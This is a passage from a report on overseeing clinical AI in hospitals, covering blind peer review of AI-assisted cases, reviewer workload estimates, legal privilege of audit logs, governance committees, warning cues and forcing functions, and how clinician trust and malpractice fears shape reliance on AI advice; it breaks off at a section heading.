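1. The hospital draws a random sample of all AI-assisted cases, including those in which the AI flagged nothing and the clinician agreed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that judge other clinical AI, recommends sampling agreements for the same reason, that both sides may have made the same error. The hospital adds triggered cases, such as those in which a later test contradicted the diagnosis. Where the log holds initial judgements, a disagreement between the initial judgement and the AI is a better trigger than one between the final report and the AI, because it also catches clinicians who switched to a wrong answer. Reviewers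 should not know which cases are random and which are triggered, and the hospital should calculate rates from the random sample only.

2. A colleague reads the case with only the evidence that was available at the time. The software hides the AI output, the clinician's name and decision, and everything that happened afterwards. The reviewer records an answer, which the software then locks.

3. The software reveals the logged sequence in order: the initial judgement, the AI output, the results that the clinician opened, and the final decision. The patient's eventual diagnosis comes last. The reviewer may revise the answer, but both versions stay on file.

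4. The reviewer classifies any error and asks the clinician about it.

5. A second colleague reads the case blind if the first reviewer disagrees with the original decision. A senior clinician also rechecks a random tenth of the other cases, as in the review protocol of *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of errors by clinical AI. That protocol also never counts "cannot determine" as a safe answer, a rule worth copying.

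| Classification | What the log shows | Question for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| AI error accepted | The clinician's initial judgement was right, but the final decision follows the AI's wrong answer | What made the AI's answer more convincing than your own? |
| Correct advice rejected | The AI was right, but the clinician kept a wrong initial judgement | What made you doubt the AI? |
| Independent error | The initial judgement was already wrong, and the AI did not offer the right answer | What did you see, and how did you interpret it? |
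| Undetermined | The AI and the final decision share an error, and the log has no initial judgement | What did you think before you saw the AI output? |

Answers to the question in the last row are the least reliable, because few clinicians will remember their first impression of a routine case three weeks later. Unless initial judgements were recorded, reviewers will have to classify many of the cases that matter most for overreliance as undetermined.

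In the earlier example of the breathless 74-year-old, the reviewer would get the chart as it stood at 14:11, without the AI's suggestion of pneumonia or the next day's ultrasound scan. The reviewer should see the actual chart, because a summary that listed the abnormal blood test near the top would make it much harder to overlook than it was on the day. If the reviewer opens the test and writes "heart failure", the case is an AI error accepted, because the log shows that the doctor had the same answer at 14:06 and gave it up. If the reviewer also misses the test, the department has learned that important results are easy to miss in the chart, and blaming the doctor would be unfair.

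The reviewer also has to search the log for skipped checks in cases where the final diagnosis was right, because the blind reading will not reveal a problem in those cases.

The procedure works best for images, because the second reader has almost all the information the first reader had. A reviewer of an emergency case cannot examine the patient or hear how breathless they sounded, so disagreement with the treating doctor is weaker evidence of an error than it would be in radiology.

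### Reviewer hours for 4,000 X-rays a month

Suppose a radiology department reads 4,000 X-rays a month with AI drafts. Every month it reviews a random sample of 100, another 100 in which the initial judgement and the AI disagreed, and ten in which later evidence contradicted the report. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists took an average of 189 seconds to document an X-ray without AI, which is a reasonable estimate of the time needed for a blind reading. If the reviewer disagrees with 30% of the 210 reports, as in the emergency X-ray study, 63 cases need discussion and a second reader. Suppose also that classifying each of those cases takes five minutes and that eight radiologists meet for an hour each month.

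| Task | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| First blind reading | 210 × 189 seconds | 11.0 |
| Disclosure and classification | 63 × 5 minutes | 5.3 |
| Second blind reading | 63 × 189 seconds | 3.3 |
| Senior recheck of a tenth of the rest | 15 × 189 seconds | 0.8 |
| Monthly meeting | 8 × 1 hour | 8.0 |
| Total | | 28.4 |

At Northwestern, AI drafts saved about 29 seconds per X-ray, or 33 hours over 4,000 X-rays. The review would take up most of the time saved. A department that already holds a monthly case meeting would need only about 20 extra hours. The sample doesn't need to grow with the caseload, so a department that reads 8,000 X-rays a month could do the same review and spend half as much time on it per X-ray read.

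Reviewing every disagreement would be less practical, and the workload would depend on the tool. AI and radiologists disagreed on 2.2% of the lung-clot scans, 15.6% of findings in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* and 30.3% of the English chest X-rays. At these rates, 88, 624 and 1,212 out of 4,000 cases would go to review.

*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution proposed to a section of the American Medical Association, goes further and calls for regular physician-led meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. In this department, a blind reading of every case would take 210 hours a month, more than the 178 hours the radiologists spend on the original reports. A meeting covering all 4,000 patients would have a few seconds for each and would probably lead to the same cursory approval that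 the review is supposed to detect.

### Who can see the findings

Reviewers will be less candid if a patient's lawyer can later read their comments in court. Many American states therefore make peer review records privileged, so a court normally cannot force a hospital to hand them over in a lawsuit. The ACR describes RADPEER reports as privileged and confidential, and cites a section of the Code of Virginia that prohibits their disclosure. The ACR also never learns the radiologists' names, because each practice assigns its radiologists numbers and keeps the list that matches numbers to names.

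This protection may not extend to the audit log. Peer review privilege generally covers what reviewers write and conclude, while records that a hospital makes during ordinary care remain available to courts even if reviewers have used them. An AI audit log looks much more like an ordinary record, since the software creates it for every patient whether or not anyone reviews the case. A lawyer who obtained the log of the pneumonia case could reconstruct the doctor's mistake from it, with little need for the reviewer's privileged classification. How courts will treat such logs is uncertain and may differ between states and countries.

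A hospital should therefore keep the reviewers' readings, classifications and comments in a separate peer review file, and take legal advice before the first review. It should not promise clinicians that the whole file is confidential, because only part of it may be. Some findings must also be recorded outside the file. For example, if a blind reading reveals a tumour that the patient does not know about, the clinical team has to tell the patient and record the finding in the chart, whatever that shows about the original report.

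Software vendors also need some of the review findings. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist quoted by Carey (2026) in *ECR*, argues that vendors should let radiologists report individual AI errors directly from their workflow. Sending a vendor the reviewers' comments on a colleague could weaken peer review privilege in some places. A report with only the images, the AI output and the correct finding gives the vendor what it needs to investigate the error, without including any judgement of the clinician who accepted the output.

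## Review committees and what they can change

A peer reviewer who finds that a doctor accepted a wrong AI answer can discuss the case with the doctor, but usually can't change the software, the staffing or the screen on which the answer appeared. A review committee may be able to change these. It also sees cases from many clinicians, so it can tell whether a mistake is limited to one doctor or common across the department. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an error in an AI-generated report for a particular patient.

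No published trial appears to have compared hospitals with and without a review committee for clinical AI. The best evidence on whether committees change clinicians' behaviour comes from antibiotic prescribing and medication alerts. But researchers have tested some of the changes to AI tools that a committee could order.

### Members and sources of information

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a committee with expertise in clinical care, informatics, data science, quality and safety, privacy, and law or risk management, with patients' views included where the tool affects them directly. Each tool also needs a named clinical owner. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, add a technology owner, who may come from the hospital's IT staff if a vendor supplied the tool. Both owners belong to the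 deployment team that runs the tool. A governance team oversees the deployment team and shares as few members with it as possible. This separation matters for overreliance because people who campaigned for a tool may treat frequent agreement with it as a success.

The committee gets its information from incident reports, peer review and summaries of the audit log. Incident reports are the easiest to collect, but they contain only what somebody noticed. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, yet most clinical AI is invisible to them. The audit log covers the cases nobody reported, and peer review of a random sample shows how many of those contained an error.

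Duke Health added an AI flag to its existing form for reporting patient safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's owners join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the steps taken, including for events that caused no harm. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Complaints about usability or fairness go to a separate register. Dashboards count events by tool, place and severity.

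The flag works only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. In the earlier pneumonia example, a nurse who reports the missed heart failure may see only a doctor's wrong diagnosis. A hospital with an adequate audit log could set the flag automatically whenever an AI tool had produced an output about the patient that day.

### Thresholds and powers

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to set safety thresholds before a tool goes live and to plan what to do when the tool crosses one. Nobody has established the right thresholds. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, leaves the choice of measures that should trigger action to future research. The thresholds below are therefore only illustrations.

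| Finding | Threshold | First response | Next step if the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate for one tool | Above the upper control limit | Read the cases and check for a software update or staff shortage | Change when or how the AI's answer appears |
| Abnormal results that doctors left unopened | Twice the share in the first month | Show the result beside the AI's answer | Give individual feedback |
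| The same AI error accepted by several clinicians | Three clinicians in a month | Warn users and the vendor | Exclude the patients for whom the tool fails |
| Performance on days without AI | Below the lower control limit | Look for other causes, such as workload | Schedule regular work without AI |
| Serious harm in which AI may have played a part | One case | Pause the tool the same day | Withdraw it |

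According to *Validation is not enough*, hospitals typically learn which patients had sepsis only days to weeks later, from billing codes or chart review. They can measure the amount of missing data, the number of alerts and clinicians' response times much sooner. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to review cases, though faster acceptance of alerts could mean either that the alerts have improved or that clinicians are checking them less.

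The committee's powers should match the causes it is likely to find. If doctors never see the contrary evidence, it can redesign the screen. If a tool gives poor advice about one group of patients, it can restrict the tool to other patients. It can have the vendor retrain the model or its own staff retrain the users. Joyce and colleagues would also remove access from people who seriously misuse a tool. The committee can also change a rule without changing the model, as the Bern intensive care unit did when it withheld alarms during the first hour after admission.

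Withdrawing a tool can cause harm too. Joyce and colleagues ask for a substitute workflow so that care continues when the tool is offline. The substitute matters most where clinicians may have lost skills while using the tool. A committee that expects to use its power to withdraw a tool therefore has a reason to keep clinicians practiced at working without it.

### Approval before purchase and review after launch

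Many hospitals concentrate on deciding whether to buy a tool, based on its accuracy, security and cost, but overreliance appears only once clinicians use it. Regulatory clearance is not much help either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and found that three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

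When Bryan Health, a health system described by Joyce and colleagues, considers approving an AI tool, a workgroup first decides whether the tool needs a full review. If it does, five subgroups (clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data analytics) each apply a 12-question assessment. The workgroup then combines their findings into a risk profile for the team that will introduce the tool. Bryan Health is still defining its criteria for oversight after launch, which are to include monitoring of value and return on investment.

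NYU Langone Health tests new tools in two stages between approval and general use. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* reports that the health system runs them in the background for months, then shows live alerts to a small group of physicians who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. The silent stage can reveal false alarms and missed cases, but not overreliance, because no clinician sees the output. The second stage could reveal overreliance, but physicians asked to judge a tool will probably check it more carefully than a tired colleague would six months later.

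Approval is still the best time to make later review possible. The committee can refuse a tool that doesn't log its outputs and version, and require initial judgements from clinicians where practical. It can also name the person who will monitor the figures and set the date of the first review.

Language models complicate approval because one product can perform thousands of tasks. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a platform on which frontline clinicians wrote 752 tasks of their own, which users ran 15,322 times. Only two of these tasks completed central review for use across the organisation. Requiring approval for all 752 would have overwhelmed most committees, and restrictions on who could write tasks had pushed the work into personal documents outside governance. The paper recommends letting clinicians write tasks,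 logging everything, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. That seems sensible, although a task used by only one doctor can still harm that doctor's patients.

### What the guidance asks for

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published the best-known American guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). It calls for a formal governance structure, which need not be a new committee, and regular reports to the hospital's board. It also recommends that hospitals monitor each tool according to its risk, checking those that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with administration. Under the guidance, hospitals should also report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them without knowing which hospital was involved.

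The Joint Commission and CHAI mention overreliance as a risk in their guidance, but the monitoring tasks they list are about the tool, such as validating its performance, comparing its outputs with known values and making sure that data are up to date. A hospital could complete every task without finding out whether its doctors had stopped checking the tool's outputs. The guidance is voluntary, as is the certification that the Joint Commission later based on it (described in 24x7).

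Joyce and colleagues pay more attention to users. They warn that human review of AI output is not foolproof because of automation bias, and they want hospitals to check whether safeguards work in practice after launch. They come closer than any of the other guidance to asking for a measurement of overreliance, but they don't specify one. If the safeguard is a doctor approving each output, the overreliance and uptake rates would be the obvious test.

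AHRQ's issue brief concentrates on incidents and performance. It advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting systems, and train risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or obscure its source. It also recommends comparing a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures. A difference might come from the hospital's patients or its clinicians, so the hospital needs the audit log to explain it.

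In the American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the audits in its 2026 policy appear among demands concerning tools that health insurers use to review and deny care. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* instead describes the audits under the heading of clinical decision support, which suggests the tools doctors use. The policy does not call for hospital committees to audit doctors' use of AI, but its timetable would suit them: a new audit after any material change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, and a comprehensive one at least once a year.

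### How much oversight exists after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, its authors or its journal, and the review has not been traced, so readers cannot check how its authors chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

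Even if the count is right, it supports a weaker claim than Yesil's headline. A study that reports no oversight may come from a hospital that has some, since papers about a new model often say little about what happened afterwards. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general.

Better-documented work suggests the same. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. Procurement and information governance were relatively complete when the tools went live. Monitoring plans and rules for stopping a tool were less complete, and it was unclear whom clinicians should turn to when they disagreed with the AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found limited direct evidence on live monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance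 of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks but describes real implementations as rare.

Survey figures are older and concern evaluation rather than committees. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals had such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Neither figure measures how many hospitals examined what clinicians did with the output, though presumably fewer did.

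### Do committees change what clinicians do?

Antimicrobial stewardship is the most encouraging precedent. Many hospitals have a team of infection specialists and pharmacists that monitors antibiotic use, advises doctors and can require approval for certain drugs. *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients* (Davey et al., 2017) reviewed 221 studies of efforts to improve hospital prescribing, including the work of such teams. In 29 randomised trials, the share of patients treated according to policy rose from 43% to 58%. Treatment was about two days shorter in the trials that measured it, and mortality was 11% with or without the intervention.

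A gain of 15 percentage points is large compared with the typical effect of audit and feedback. Davey and colleagues found that both restricting prescribers' choices and helping them decide worked, and that restrictions worked better when combined with help. However, a few of the studies raised concerns that restrictions delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and other doctors.

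The result carries over to clinical AI only in part. It shows that a hospital body with expertise, data and real powers can change experienced doctors' decisions and check for harm while doing so. But stewardship teams can usually judge a prescription against a written policy, and they can often phone the doctor while the patient is still on the drug. A committee that reads last month's AI figures can do neither. Getting doctors to follow a policy is also simpler than getting them to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The closest equivalent in AI would be a small team that contacts doctors the same day if they dropped their initial judgement for the AI's answer without opening a relevant result.

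Committees that review medication alerts deal with the opposite of overreliance, because doctors ignore most of the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Override rates for AI may be lower. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* gives a range of 12% to 38%, but only four of its 50 studies reported an override rate. A low override rate, like a high agreement rate, is not in itself a good sign.

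Vanderbilt University Medical Center had clinicians review its alerts and propose changes under central oversight. McCoy and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that the programme examined 84 alerts of all kinds in two three-month rounds and reduced the number of alerts shown by more than 70,000 a week, or about 15%. This shows that a review body can change a tool quickly. The drop in alerts does not measure whether clinicians then paid more attention to the remaining ones.

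Forcing clinicians to respond has a stronger effect but can delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either usual practice or an alert that almost completely blocked the combination of a blood thinner and a certain antibiotic. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. A committee that blocks doctors from accepting or rejecting AI advice in certain situations needs to give them a fast way to override the block and to count the delays.

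### Warning cues

Training alone did not prevent errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so the same research group then tested a change to the screen. A committee that finds overreliance will often want to order more training, but that may not be enough on its own.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe this second trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from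 different families produced the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a change a committee can order improves the decisions of clinicians who receive faulty AI advice. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be small. The group with cues saw both the general accuracy figure and the light on each case, so the trial can't show whether the figure helped or only the light did. The abstract gives a single difference rather than separate results for right and wrong advice, which a committee would need to rule out a rise in underreliance.

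The cues may also have worked unusually well because the researchers planted the errors. A second model can easily detect that someone has altered a sound recommendation. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may make the same one and mark it green, which would falsely reassure the doctor. Before adopting such cues, a committee should run them on wrong recommendations from its own log, without showing doctors the results, and count how many are marked green.

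### Who should answer first?

A committee can also decide whether clinicians see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both.

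| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3.0 points higher than those who gave their own first (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This seems to count against asking for an initial judgement, which earlier research had linked to less deference.

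However, the trial could hardly have detected the benefit of an initial judgement. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone did better than the physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore tested the uptake of good advice more than overreliance. Even so, among the 146 cases in which the physician answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52 after the AI gave its opinion. The comparison with conventional resources also has a weakness, because the 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who then consulted the AI. Some of them might have improved simply by looking at the case again.

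Everett and colleagues noticed another problem with asking the physician first. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these seem to have influenced the AI's answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but 3% of the time when the AI did. If a committee requires initial judgements, the software should therefore hide them from the model until it has given its own answer.

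### Making people think first

The idea of slowing users down predates these trials. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement with a step such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI misidentified in a quarter of the questions.

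Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The study measured whether participants identified the right ingredient.

| Measure | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
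| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs considerably reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, since people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. These averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the designs seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

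When the AI was wrong, participants also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A committee that selects a design by asking clinicians which they prefer could therefore choose the one that protects patients least. The experiment is a limited guide to clinical practice, because its participants were not clinicians and had no patients to worry about. A doctor who faces a 30-second wait in every case may spend it on another task.

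### How committees fail

A committee without authority can only advise the department that bought the tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of control. Often nobody is clearly responsible, which Agyei (2026) calls an accountability vacuum in *Beyond the algorithm*. Agyei argues for assigning particular people to monitor and correct a tool over its whole life. A committee needs the right to switch a tool off without the consent of the department that uses it, and someone must be able to use that right at night.

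When committees meet infrequently, errors accumulate between meetings. In the earlier example, 70 of every 1,000 cases combine a wrong AI answer with a right initial judgement. If clinicians use the tool 1,000 times a month and a software update raises the overreliance rate from 30% to 70%, they will abandon 28 more right answers every month. If the warning arrives at a random time, a committee that meets monthly will discuss it half a month later on average, after clinicians have made 14 extra errors. A committee that meets quarterly will discuss it after 42. Letting the tool's clinical owner pause it between meetings would avoid most of these errors.

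Once a tool is in use, it usually stays by default unless someone proves that it does harm. This kind of approval is less visible, and the people best placed to prove harm may have stopped checking. An approval that expires after a year, or after a major update, shifts the burden of proof to the clinical owner, who must bring figures on overreliance and uptake to keep the tool. If the owner brings only an agreement rate, the committee can require better figures.

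Vendors may refuse to share data on errors, training or updates. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to settle responsibility for monitoring during procurement, when they can still choose another product. Joyce and colleagues propose that contracts require vendors to give notice of version changes that could affect safety. A hospital that has already signed a weak contract can still measure overreliance without seeing inside the model, by keeping its own records of the AI's outputs and its clinicians' decisions. Finding the cause will be harder, particularly if the hospital can't tell when the vendor changed the software.

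Some AI use never reaches the committee. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* notes that clinicians and patients often use AI outside formal governance. Restricting the official tool may push more clinicians towards such use, so a committee should ask them what they would use instead before it restricts the tool.

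## Effects on trust, professional identity and fear of liability

Clinicians can get around a check they resent. They can enter the first diagnosis that comes to mind as their initial judgement, or ask a chatbot that the hospital does not log. How well audit logs, peer review and committees work therefore depends partly on how clinicians feel about them. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a stronger motive to avoid the log than one who finds it tedious.

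Nobody appears to have measured how any of the three checks affects trust in a working hospital. The evidence comes mainly from medical students, mock jurors and members of the public who read about invented cases.

### Three kinds of trust

Clinicians may trust the AI, the hospital that monitors its use, both or neither. Patients also have to decide whether to trust the hospital. The same oversight measure can raise one kind of trust and lower another. If a committee reports that a tool misses one cancer in six, doctors should trust the tool less, but they may trust the committee more.

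A hospital should want calibrated trust, meaning that clinicians trust the AI as much as its reliability on the case in hand warrants, so more trust is not always better. Clinicians' trust in the hospital also matters, because reviewers need candid answers about why a doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The table lists plausible effects of each check, but no one has tested them directly.

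| Check | Clinicians' trust in the AI | Clinicians' trust in the hospital | Patients' trust in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Better calibrated, if clinicians get to see the tool's errors | Lower, if they expect managers or lawyers to read it | Higher, if the hospital can explain an error afterwards |
| Peer review | Better calibrated, if colleagues discuss where the AI fails | Higher if reviewers are fair, lower if findings lead to punishment | Little change, since patients seldom hear of it |
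| Review committee | Up or down with the figures it publishes | Higher, if it fixes tools that clinicians complain about | Higher, if patients know that someone can stop a faulty tool |

Patients' trust is already low. University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that 65.8% of adults surveyed had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted their health system more in general were also more confident that it would protect them from AI. Newer polling described in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* suggests that more adults are open to AI in healthcare if a human conducts a final review, but a doctor who relies too much on AI doesn't really check its output.

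### Signing for AI-supported decisions

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) tested one form of accountability on 292 people in Germany. Of these, 278 (95%) were medical students, eight were physicians and six were nurses. Each participant read about a fictitious tool that estimated a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours.

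The researchers randomly varied whether the tool explained its risk score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether users had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the preventive measures they planned. Participants then rated how much they trusted the tool and how much it threatened their professional identity (their sense of who they are as doctors or nurses). For example, they rated whether the tool would reduce their control over clinical decisions. In the table, β is the estimated effect of adding each feature.

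| Feature | Trust in the tool | Perceived threat to professional identity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the risk score | β = .508, P < .001 | β = .351, P = .02 |
| Detailed treatment advice | β = .262, P = .009 | β = −.072, P = .54 |
| Required signature | β = .024, P = .81 | β = .339, P = .004 |

Requiring a signature left trust in the tool unchanged but made participants feel slightly more threatened. The paper's correlations imply that participants who had to sign scored about 0.17 points higher on the five-point threat scale, before statistical adjustment. The average across all participants was only 1.9, so most felt little threat. The explanation raised both trust and threat, so people can trust a tool more and still feel diminished by it.

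The experiment measured attitudes to an imaginary tool and did not test whether having to sign would make participants check more carefully. A signature requirement could have that effect even if it made them uncomfortable. Medical students also have less experience of being responsible for treatment than the doctors who would have to sign, so they may find the idea more or less alarming than those doctors would.

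Ackerhans and colleagues recommend that AI systems avoid accountability requests that expose users' personal information, and that legal standards free individual practitioners from having to validate AI output. These recommendations go further than the data support, because the experiment measured one drawback of accountability and none of its possible benefits. Clinicians might feel less threatened if they had to record an initial judgement instead of signing for the AI's answer, but no one has compared the two.

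### Reactions to monitoring

There is little direct evidence on how clinicians react when a hospital monitors them through health-record logs. The closest precedent that Ackerhans and colleagues cite is a signature requirement for electronic prescriptions, which initially frustrated prescribers and made them prefer paper but became less of a barrier over time. A hospital should therefore not judge a logging programme by complaints in its first month. It should, however, watch for clinicians using chatbots on their personal phones, which is the modern equivalent of going back to paper.

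Ackerhans and colleagues also describe how tracking could affect doctors who get no feedback from it. Managers, insurers and regulators can use electronic records to oversee treatment decisions, and doctors who feel constantly watched may change their behaviour without being told to. If they also expect the record to appear in a lawsuit, they may take precautions that protect them legally but don't help the patient. These arguments come from earlier research on technology at work, and the experiment did not test them.

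The small study described earlier fits this account, since radiologists followed wrong AI results more often when they believed the hospital would keep those results on file. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of stress in the profession, reports that some institutions do keep a permanent record of AI findings on the images. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

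It is less certain how common such fears are about AI itself. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys and estimated that 38% of clinicians worried about accountability for the AI's misdiagnoses, but the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%. The survey with the 85% figure included far fewer people familiar with AI than one in which 19% were worried. Familiarity may reduce the worry, though four surveys cannot establish that.

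### Doctors who overrule the AI

Lawyers once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, with 1,356 US adults as potential jurors. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI tool to recommend chemotherapy doses. The tool recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

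Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case. American juries instead weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

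| AI advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians in the third row, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

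In every group, participants judged a physician who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the advice was nonstandard, the 2026 paper found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not prevent the use of medical AI. The same result is less welcome for a hospital worried about overreliance, because it gives doctors a legal reason to accept the software's advice.

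However, the physician who rejected standard advice both overruled the AI and gave an unusual dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. Among those who gave the standard dose, physicians who overruled the AI scored 1.22 points lower in 2020 than those who followed it, and 0.42 points lower in the later US sample. The gap was 0.30 points among German adults and 0.24 among German physicians, though chance could explain the latter. Standard care therefore seems to be a weaker defence before an American jury when the AI advised something else.

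The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank between the two US samples, from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed in other ways. Both studies used a single invented cancer case, and participants read a summary instead of attending a trial. The German physicians came from academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

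### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. One group read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other about one who missed a cancer. Some participants learned that an AI had also missed the problem, others that the AI had found it, and some also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or their family.

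| What mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were not significantly more lenient when the radiologist and the AI agreed than when no AI was used. They judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the two disagreed, although the radiologist had made the same mistake in every version. In the brain bleed case, this difference disappeared when jurors learned that half of the AI's positive results were false. The same information helped the radiologist much less in the cancer case.

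Hindsight makes the fear of liability worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. An AI mark on the stored image points out the abnormality, and its time stamp shows that the mark was made before the patient came to harm.

### When fear favours advice a doctor doubts

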